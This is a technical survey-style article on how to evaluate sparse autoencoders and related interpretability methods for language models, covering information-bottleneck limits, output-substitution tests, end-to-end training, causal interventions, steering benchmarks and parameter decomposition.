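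The length of the code depended heavily on which inputs were treated as equivalent. On handwritten digits, Dubois and colleagues tried three sets of changes that all preserved the digit's identity but let the code discard progressively more of everything else. The codes took 185, 79 and 5.7 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits, so the last code was fairly close to the minimum.

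### Relevant information can still be unreadable

The relabelling problem from rate-distortion theory remains. Scrambling a code with an invertible function changes neither its rate nor its information about $Y$, so the bottleneck objective gives the readable and scrambled versions the same score. For example, we could replace each number of heads in the coin code with its own arbitrary symbol. Relevance determines what information the code keeps, but not how the code divides it into parts. Dubois and colleagues list the interpretability of their compressed representations as an open issue.

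Another problem arises when $Y$ is a deterministic function of $X$, as when every image has exactly one correct label. The most information a code can keep about $Y$ then equals its rate, up to a limit of $H(Y)$. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, proved that trivial codes are optimal at every rate. One such code sends $Y$ itself with probability $\alpha$ and an uninformative symbol otherwise.

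Suppose each text has one of four equally common topics: law, medicine, sport or cooking. At a rate of one bit, all of these codes are optimal:

- name the topic half the time, at random, and otherwise send a blank
- report whether the topic is in the group "law or medicine" or the group "sport or cooking"
- report whether it is in the group "law or cooking" or the group "medicine or sport"

Each keeps exactly one bit about the topic. A person would probably prefer the second code, but the bottleneck has no reason to.

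Changing $\beta$ does not help much either. In the deterministic case, every $\beta$ above 1 gives a code that keeps all the information about $Y$ and nothing else, and every $\beta$ below 1 gives an empty code. Kolchinsky and colleagues squared the rate, which makes the points in between reachable. Their networks then sorted handwritten digits into a few clusters, but the clusters had no evident meaning. One run put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

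This case applies to a language model's activation after the last layer if $Y$ is the most probable next token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that activation alone, so $Y$ is a function of it and the trivial codes are optimal. In a middle layer, $Y$ is a function of the activations of the current and earlier tokens together. It is usually not a function of the current token's activation alone, because later attention modules also use the earlier tokens' activations.

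If $Y$ is a token sampled at random from the model's probabilities, the activation does not determine it. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a result that the curve cannot be a straight line if every value of $Y$ has a nonzero probability for every $X$. A language model's standard output step gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so an unrestricted sample meets this condition. Randomly blanking out a good code is then no longer optimal. But the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, and Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved that trivial codes are close to optimal when $Y$ is nearly deterministic. Relabelled codes remain exactly optimal in every case.

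### Someone has to choose what is relevant

Tishby and colleagues objected to rate-distortion theory because picking a distortion measure amounts to picking features arbitrarily. The information bottleneck instead requires choosing a variable $Y$ that the code should keep information about. This choice is easier to explain than a distortion formula, but it still determines which features the code keeps. In their speech example, $Y$ could be the words or the speaker's identity, and a code for one may discard the other.

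An unforeseen use may therefore need information that the code discarded. Dubois and colleagues warn that a code built on captions may make it impossible to mark the outlines of objects in an image. They suggest keeping one original copy and compressing only the duplicates. Researchers who study a language model can instead recover the activations by running the model again. But this doesn't help if the dictionary has dropped a concept that nobody knew to look for. Training an SAE to protect declared tasks carries the same risk.

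### One bottleneck for each named concept

Relabelling is much less of a problem if each part of the code has its own relevance variable. Concept bottleneck models offer a way to test this. These classifiers have an internal layer in which each component has to predict one human-labelled concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The model predicts the final answer, such as the species, from that layer.

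Despite the name, this design does not limit the information in each component. A component $Z_j$ can predict its concept $C_j$ perfectly and also carry unrelated details, a problem known as leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty on

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j),$$

the information that a component carries about the input beyond its own concept. If the penalty reaches zero, a component for "French" cannot also store whether the text is a question, except as far as being in French already predicts it. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty amounts to pulling the component towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent.

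To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the list of concepts and calculated how much of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute was removed by the components, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. The table compares ordinary models with those under the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with controlled properties, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

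| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty eliminated measured leakage on the two controlled datasets, but accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts reveal little about the answer. The ordinary models had therefore been relying on information outside the list. A weaker penalty on Shapes3D cut leakage to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%, which shows that a model can bypass its concepts with very little leakage.

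The effect was much smaller on photographs. Leakage barely changed on CIFAR-10, and the difference on CUB was within the variation between runs. Accuracy at predicting the concepts fell by no more than half a percentage point.

The models also responded better to corrections. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, the ordinary models sometimes made more errors as the number of corrections grew, because each replacement also overwrote other information in the component. Models with a weak or moderate penalty generally improved the most. On AwA2, which had little leakage initially, all the methods responded about equally well.

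*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the total information that the concept layer carries about the input. Scrambling the concepts within the layer would not change this total, so only the concept labels keep each component tied to its own concept. The paper tests two versions of the penalty on seven kinds of concept bottleneck model.

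On CUB, both versions raised accuracy for all seven. In one common design, the first version raised accuracy at naming the species from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered a leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0. The average accuracy over a series of corrections rose from 54% to 66%. On AwA2, the first version lowered accuracy for four of the seven.

It is less clear that compression caused the gains. Tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive, and some ordinary models carried less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful information, while theirs compress selectively. That would fit their finding that the penalised models carried more information about the answer, but it also means that a lower rate alone does not explain the reduced leakage.

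Both methods need labels for every concept during training. An SAE is trained without labels, so there is no $C_j$ to put in the penalty. A researcher could label a few known concepts, but the other latents could mix concepts as freely as before.

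## Is keeping the model's output unchanged a better test?

Comparing the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction is a better test than squared error of whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. The model's own prediction determines which information is relevant, so nobody has to list concepts or label examples. However, the test covers the reconstruction as a whole, so it does not show whether any individual latent stands for a concept.

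### Running the model on a reconstruction

A substitution test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Run it again, but replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so that the later layers have to work from the reconstruction.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

One way to compare the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction is by added loss, which is the loss with the reconstruction minus the original loss. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The other common measure is the KL divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones, which is stricter because it covers every token the model might have predicted. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 50%, "Lyon" 40% and "Nice" 10%, and the reconstruction changes these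 to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next token is "Paris", the added loss is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats.

### Loss recovered

Many papers convert added loss into a score called loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that raises the loss as much as zero ablation scores 0.

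The loss recovered score can make a damaging reconstruction look nearly perfect. If the original loss is 3.0 nats, the zero-ablation loss is 12.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, the score is 8.7/9.0, or 97%. But the added loss of 0.3 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by 26%. That added loss is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The score is high because zero ablation raises the loss so much. In this example, it raises the loss to 12.0, which is worse than the 10.8 from giving 50,000 tokens equal probability.

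The zero-ablation baseline also varies between layers of the same model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an original loss of 2.29 for Qwen2.5-3B, with zero-ablation losses of 15.98 at layer 12 and 23.30 at layer 24. One SAE design scored 0.95 at both layers, but that score corresponds to an added loss of about 0.7 nats at layer 12 and 1.1 nats at layer 24.

### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

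For a small reconstruction error $e=\hat x-x$, the change in the model's prediction is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top F\,e,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to movement in each direction. Squared error is $e^\top e$, so it treats all directions as equally sensitive. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an error of length 0.1 changes the output by 0.5 nats in the first direction and 0.005 nats in the second.

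Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, revisited a puzzling result that Wes Gurnee had reported earlier that year. Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions and found that the reconstruction errors changed the model's output about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as random errors of the same length. This suggested that SAEs were losing something particularly important to the model.

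Lee and Heimersheim argued that the random errors were a poor baseline. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones and used the difference between the two activations in each pair as the direction of the error. These errors generally changed the output about as much as SAE errors did, and the effects were nearly the same at layer 6. The match was worse at some other layers, so the new baseline explains much of Gurnee's gap but perhaps not all of it.

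The experiment still shows that two kinds of random error with the same length can have different average effects. Variance is also not a reliable guide to which errors matter. At layer 6, errors that followed the activations' covariance did more damage than errors in arbitrary directions, but Quemy found that moving along the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's final layer did less damage.

SAE errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that small shifts away from a real activation hardly change GPT-2's output, but artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked this stability, even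 when they had realistic statistics.

### Explained variance and added loss in Qwen models

In the Qwen3 models, explained variance and preserved performance can diverge widely. He and colleagues found substantial explained variance at nearly every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, but SAEs for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's performance well only in layers 0 and 1. Performance dropped markedly for SAEs in layers 2 to 4 and gradually recovered in later layers. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the loss added by the SAEs.

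In Qwen3-4B, SAEs for attention outputs explained more variance than SAEs for the MLP outputs of the middle layers, but they preserved the model's predictions less well. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, which may make errors in them more harmful, but they did not test this explanation.

### Training on the output

If output is the better test, an obvious step is to train on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared-error term in the SAE loss with a KL divergence:

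$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Training updates only the SAE, but each step still has to run the language model's later layers and send gradients back through them. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

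An end-to-end SAE might produce the right output by activating parts of the later layers that the model does not normally use for that text. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an extra penalty on squared error at every later layer. The table compares SAEs for the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose loss without an SAE is 3.139.

| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Added loss (nats) |
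|---|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| Activation error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| Output | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |

For the same added loss, an ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as one trained only to keep the model's output unchanged. With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the ordinary SAE. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use part of their limited code to represent things that hardly affect the output.

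The SAEs trained only on output had much larger activation errors at their own layer and every later one. They also learned quite different latents from different random seeds, so many sets of latents can apparently produce nearly the same output. The extra penalty brought the errors in later layers close to those of an ordinary SAE and made the latents more consistent between seeds, while keeping most of the improvement in preserving the model's output.

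Braun and colleagues found that the extra penalty did not lower automated interpretability scores. SAEs trained with it scored no differently from ordinary SAEs when L0 was similar, and scored higher in two of the three layers tested when the added loss was similar.

It is less clear whether end-to-end training finds directions that matter more to the model. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the dictionary vectors of latents that were not active in the text. At an L0 of about 30, the vectors from SAEs trained only on output had the least effect on the model's predictions. They caution that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may not be fair. A set of latents can also preserve the output well even if no single latent has a large effect.

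### A short fine-tune gives much of the benefit

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper method, which is to train an SAE on squared error as usual and use the output only for the last 25 million tokens. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

plus any sparsity penalty. For each batch, $\alpha$ is the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, so both terms carry equal weight and the total stays on the same scale as before. This lets the sparsity penalty carry over from ordinary training with little adjustment.

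The fine-tune reduced added loss by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0s of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At an L0 of 20, it did worse and had not fully converged.

Much of the gain seems to come from a simple correction. A fine-tune that changed the SAE's weight matrices only by adding rank-2 matrices achieved more than half of the full improvement. Adding a small linear layer after an unchanged SAE achieved about 60% of it, and combining that layer with the fine-tune helped very little more. Karvonen also describes earlier work that left the SAE unchanged and adjusted the language model around it, with similar gains. The added loss can therefore fall substantially without any change to the dictionary.

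The effects on SAEBench's concept measures were mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. SAEs trained end to end from the start added about as much loss as the fine-tuned ones but scored notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. SCR and TPP are unreliable, so the absorption and RAVEL results are stronger evidence.

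Karvonen offers two possible explanations, but the benchmark scores cannot show which is right. The first is that end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so each batch contains related activations, which may harm learning. However, larger batches made little difference when tested in fine-tuning. The second is that end-to-end SAEs are more faithful to the model's computations, and those computations are more tangled than the concept measures allow for.

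### A certificate for reconstructions

A substitution test on a sample of text leaves some uncertainty about other text of the same kind. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes a certificate that accounts for this uncertainty. It uses the SAE's reconstructions to calculate an upper bound on the original model's average loss.

They first run the SAE on calibration text and collect every latent that becomes active. On separate evaluation text, they then measure the loss when the SAE can use only latents from this pool. The bound is

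$$R(M)\;\le\;R(h_G)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss, and $R(h_G)$ is the average loss with the restricted SAE. The gap $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The last term covers inputs that need a latent outside the pool, where $\eta$ is the share of such inputs and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate holds with 95% confidence and adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluation sample grows.

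The proof assumes that the evaluation texts are independent random samples from one distribution, and that the model, SAE and pool are fixed beforehand. It also requires a loss with an upper limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the loss by averaging the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so no token's probability can fall close to zero.

They count a certificate as informative if the bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. This is a weak standard. At layer 20, the terms sum to 8.73 + 3.45 + 0.34 = 12.52 bits before the sampling margin, so the certificate passes with enough data. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits. If no latents were missing from the pool and the reconstruction only increased the loss, the bound would approach $5.29+2\epsilon$. An SAE could then add up to about 5.8 bits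 (4 nats) of loss and still pass.

The table shows how the same model behaves with reconstructions at four layers. The original model gets 63% right on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible of four endings.

| Layer | Added loss (bits) | Most likely token unchanged | HellaSwag accuracy | Certificate can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 1% | 27% | No |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18% | 40% | No |
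| 20 | 3.4 | 36% | 44% | Yes |
| 30 | 0.9 | 67% | 58% | Yes |

At layer 20, the reconstruction changes the model's top-ranked token about two-thirds of the time, so passing the test is no evidence that the model still behaves normally. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the improvement in later layers to two causes. The reconstructions there were closer to the original, even when the researchers compared predictions after only one more layer, and errors grew less on their way to the output. Layers differed much less in GPT-2 small.

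These figures probably make the Llama SAEs look worse than they are. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active latents per token so that all their SAEs had the same limit, but the Llama SAEs were trained with 192. They also used short sequences of 32 tokens.

Measuring the model's loss directly gives a much tighter bound than the certificate does, as the paper acknowledges. The certificate's terms are useful mainly for locating the problem, since a poor reconstruction and a missing latent increase different terms.

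### What an unchanged output leaves open

The identity map passes every substitution test perfectly. Both exact codes in the earlier example, "court plus verdict" and "court plus judge", would too, even if only one of them described the text correctly.

Concept scores can also get worse while the output score improves slightly. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Qwen3-8B on different amounts of data, with an L0 of about 86. Increasing the data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised loss recovered from 0.984 to 0.989, but also raised the absorption score from 0.03 to 0.12, where lower is better. Single-latent probing fell from 0.70 to 0.67, which is close to the smallest difference that test can detect. The automated interpretability score rose slightly.

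Averages can hide damage to particular tasks. Deshpande inserted the reconstructions from his three pairs of SAEs into the frozen GPT-2 small. On 2,048 sequences of web text, the decoder-preserving SAEs, which he had trained to protect linear readouts, changed the output slightly less than the ordinary SAEs they were paired with, with KL divergences 0.974 to 0.991 times as large. He then tested indirect-object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In all three pairs, the model was less accurate with the decoder-preserving SAE than with the ordinary one, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points.

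The drop is small, but it did not show up in the web-text average. If such sentences made up one in 10,000 tokens, an extra loss of 1 nat on each of those tokens would raise the average by only 0.0001 nats. A rare behaviour that matters for safety could also get worse with little change in the average.

A good result also applies only to text like the test data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificates for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B still passed when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but all failed when every token was random. Random tokens are an extreme case, but the difference described earlier between web-text and chat SAEs shows that ordinary changes of subject or format can matter too.

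Finally, the later layers may turn a wrong decomposition into the right output. Suppose a text mentions Paris and later asks for the capital of France. The model could answer by recalling the capital or by copying the city's name from earlier in the text. If it recalls the capital but the reconstruction activates the direction for copying, the answer will still be "Paris". Someone who read the latents would have the wrong explanation of a correct answer. Braun and colleagues' penalty on errors in later layers makes this less likely, but it does not show which latents the model's answer depends on.

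## Do the parts play the causal role that their names suggest?

Calling a latent "French" could mean that it is active when the text is in French, which is a correlation. The name could also mean that changing the latent changes the model's output. The strongest claim is that later layers use the latent's ordinary values as information about whether the text is in French.

### Three interventions on one example

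Imagine a model that is about to answer "yes" in the language of the text. One layer has three latents, A, B and C. Later layers compute the score

$$s = 2A + 2C - 3$$

and give "oui" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and "yes" the rest. On French texts, A is 3, B is 2 and C is 0. On English texts, all three are 0. The probability of "oui" is therefore 0.95 on French texts and 0.05 on English ones.

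The same edit works for every intervention. The experimenter encodes the activation, sets latent $i$ to a new value $a$, decodes, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this procedure to steer models. Because the decoder only adds up vectors, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + \big(a - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i .$$

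The interventions differ in how the experimenter chooses $a$:

- **Ablation** sets $a$ to 0 on a text where the latent is active.
- **Steering** sets $a$ to a chosen value, often a large one, to push the output towards the concept. Some researchers add a multiple of $d_i$ instead of fixing the latent's value.
- **Interchange** sets $a$ to the latent's value on a different text, as in a RAVEL edit.

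The table gives the probability of "oui" after each one.

| Latent | Tracks French? | Ablation, French text | Steering to 3, English text | Value copied from French to English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| C | No | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

Latents A and B detect French equally well, but only A affects the answer. Ablation shows that the answer on French texts depends on A. Steering shows only that pushing along A or C produces "oui". C is always zero on ordinary text, so the model cannot be using it to record the language. Interchange gives better evidence of use because it sets each latent to a value that the model itself produced.

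A single successful swap still does not show that A's name is correct. If A were also active on Italian texts, swaps between French and English would work just as well. The experimenter has to predict the results of many swaps, including some that should change nothing. For example, copying A from an Italian text should not produce "oui", and copying it from a French question into an English statement should not add a question mark.

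### Matching latents that are never active

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether latents that match a known concept's direction also affect the output. A toy network was trained to compress 32 synthetic concepts, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions and recover them. It kept 22 and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and audited two of them. The first, with four active latents per input, matched all 22 concepts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The second, with 13, matched only about a tenth of them. Bal calls the second SAE "degraded", although using 13 active latents gave about 34 times less reconstruction error on average than using four.

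For each concept, Bal took the latent with the closest dictionary vector and generated inputs that contained only that concept. The ablation test set the latent to zero and compared the drop in the network's output for the concept with the average change in its outputs for the other concepts. The steering test forced the latent on when the concept was absent. Bal called a latent causally inert if it was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained its concept. Ablating such a latent has no effect because it is already zero.

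In the first run, 2 of 22 latents were inert in the first SAE and 17 of 22 (77%) in the second. The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of latents that passed the 0.90 threshold, but only one of the 17 did. Bal then retrained both SAEs with a repeatable procedure. The first SAE again had 2 inert latents among 22 matches, and the second had 3 among 18, so the comparable rates are 9% and 17%. The second SAE's matches rose from two or three to 18, which shows how much it depended on details of training.

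All five inert cases in the repeat had the same cause. The network had stored some concepts in pairs, as opposite directions along one line, and each SAE had learned one latent per line. Bal's matching score ignored the sign, so each of these latents counted as a nearly perfect match for both concepts in its pair. But the latents cannot take negative values, so each was active for only one of the two. Keeping the sign would have ruled out the match with the inactive concept, so the scoring convention is partly responsible for the result.

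The shared latents could still steer the concepts they never detected, so a latent can be very effective for producing a concept even when it is useless for monitoring it. When Bal forced the shared latents to negative values, the output for the missing concept rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 handwritten concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven matches passed, and one of them was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The toy results come from one small network and one training run per SAE, with concepts presented one at a time. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is in language models.

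### Steering against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler ways of detecting concepts and steering a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using automatic descriptions of SAE latents. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

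$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2.

The detection column below gives the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Difference in means uses the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text as its direction. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
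|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Latents chosen with labelled data were much better detectors but no better at steering. The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, yet the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference in means. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that steering with a direction will produce the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs scored low partly because the descriptions often named particular words and missed broader ideas.

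Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which activate on patterns in the input text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. To find output features, they list the tokens that a latent's dictionary vector should promote, amplify the latent after the words "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. Few latents scored highly on both input and output measures. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones.

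On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a high output score raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. These gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against AxBench's published scores rather than their own unfiltered latents. Filtering removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 on both layers.

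One of their examples suggests that steering scores can understate a latent's causal role. Steering with a latent that was active on the word "primary" did not make the model write about anything primary. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent that means "the current word is 'primary'" should have this effect, so its low steering score is no reason to reject the name.

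Jørgensen and Hansen instead found latents by matching them to the topic tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Leaving out the filter for output effect made only a modest difference, which surprised them because their remaining criteria were purely correlational.

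This seems to contradict AxBench, but the two studies selected latents differently. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could limit theirs to concepts that some latent matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen also used simpler topic labels, and prompting scored higher in their study too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents with the highest correlation scores were not the best choice for steering.

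### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and an average steering score under AxBench's rules, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

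$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way}-\text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50. Among those with an L0 of 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

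Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the output. They amplified one latent at a time, measured the change in the log-probability of the model's top token, and tried groups of latents that caused large changes.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score (Arad and colleagues' method) | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
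| Large change in top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output-score method. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' average gains over no selection. Wang and colleagues kept the best-steering group for each SAE, which may inflate the result. After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero.

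This is good evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because the study compares averages for whole SAEs. An interpretable latent could still tend to steer better than an uninterpretable one in the same SAE. The steering scores are also low and come from 100 latents per SAE, and noise in such scores makes any correlation look smaller.

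### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions can test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm as well as a single latent. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. It needs a simple algorithm that might describe the network, and a map $\pi$ from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) writes the condition as

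$$\pi\big(\mathrm{do}(v\leftarrow f)\big)=\mathrm{do}\big(\pi(v)\leftarrow\omega(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(v\leftarrow f)$ means setting the network part $v$ by the rule $f$, and $\omega$ translates that rule into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

In the earlier example, the algorithm could have one variable, "language", and output "oui" when its value is French. If $\pi$ maps latent A to "language", copying A from a French text into an English one corresponds to setting "language" to French, and both the network and the algorithm output "oui". If $\pi$ maps B to "language" instead, copying B changes the algorithm's output to "oui" but the network still outputs "yes", so that map fails the test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the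 network and the algorithm agree.

Passing the test does not identify a unique algorithm. A circuit is always a valid abstraction of itself, for example, but that abstraction explains nothing. More seriously, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any nonlinear function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and convert any change to them into an activation that gives the required output, in which case the experimenter is attributing the map's computation to the network.

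This problem arises in practice, as nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models. The map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity may be informative even when accuracy is not. The paper concludes that causal abstraction explains nothing unless researchers restrict the map in advance.

An SAE imposes such a restriction if each variable has to correspond to one latent. The restriction weakens when researchers search thousands of latents or use labelled data to fit a mask over them. On one layer, partly random SAEs matched trained ones on the RAVEL benchmark.

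### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the model's weights and tests the parts causally during training. Removing the parts that a given input does not need must leave the output unchanged. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, which needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to VPD, or adversarial parameter decomposition.

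SPD and VPD write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

A subcomponent measures the strength of one direction, $v_c$, in the incoming activation and outputs that amount of another direction, $u_c$. A small trained network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and compares the model's output with the original. The fraction of a subcomponent that can be removed therefore grows as its importance falls, from none at an importance of 1 to any fraction at 0.

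| Loss term | What it penalises | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mismatch | Difference between the summed subcomponents and the original weights | Yes | Yes |
| Random removal | Change in output when all layers lose random amounts of unimportant subcomponents | Yes | Yes |
| Random removal by layer | The same, with one layer altered at a time | Yes | No |
| Adversarial removal | Change in output under removals chosen to do as much damage as possible | No | Yes |
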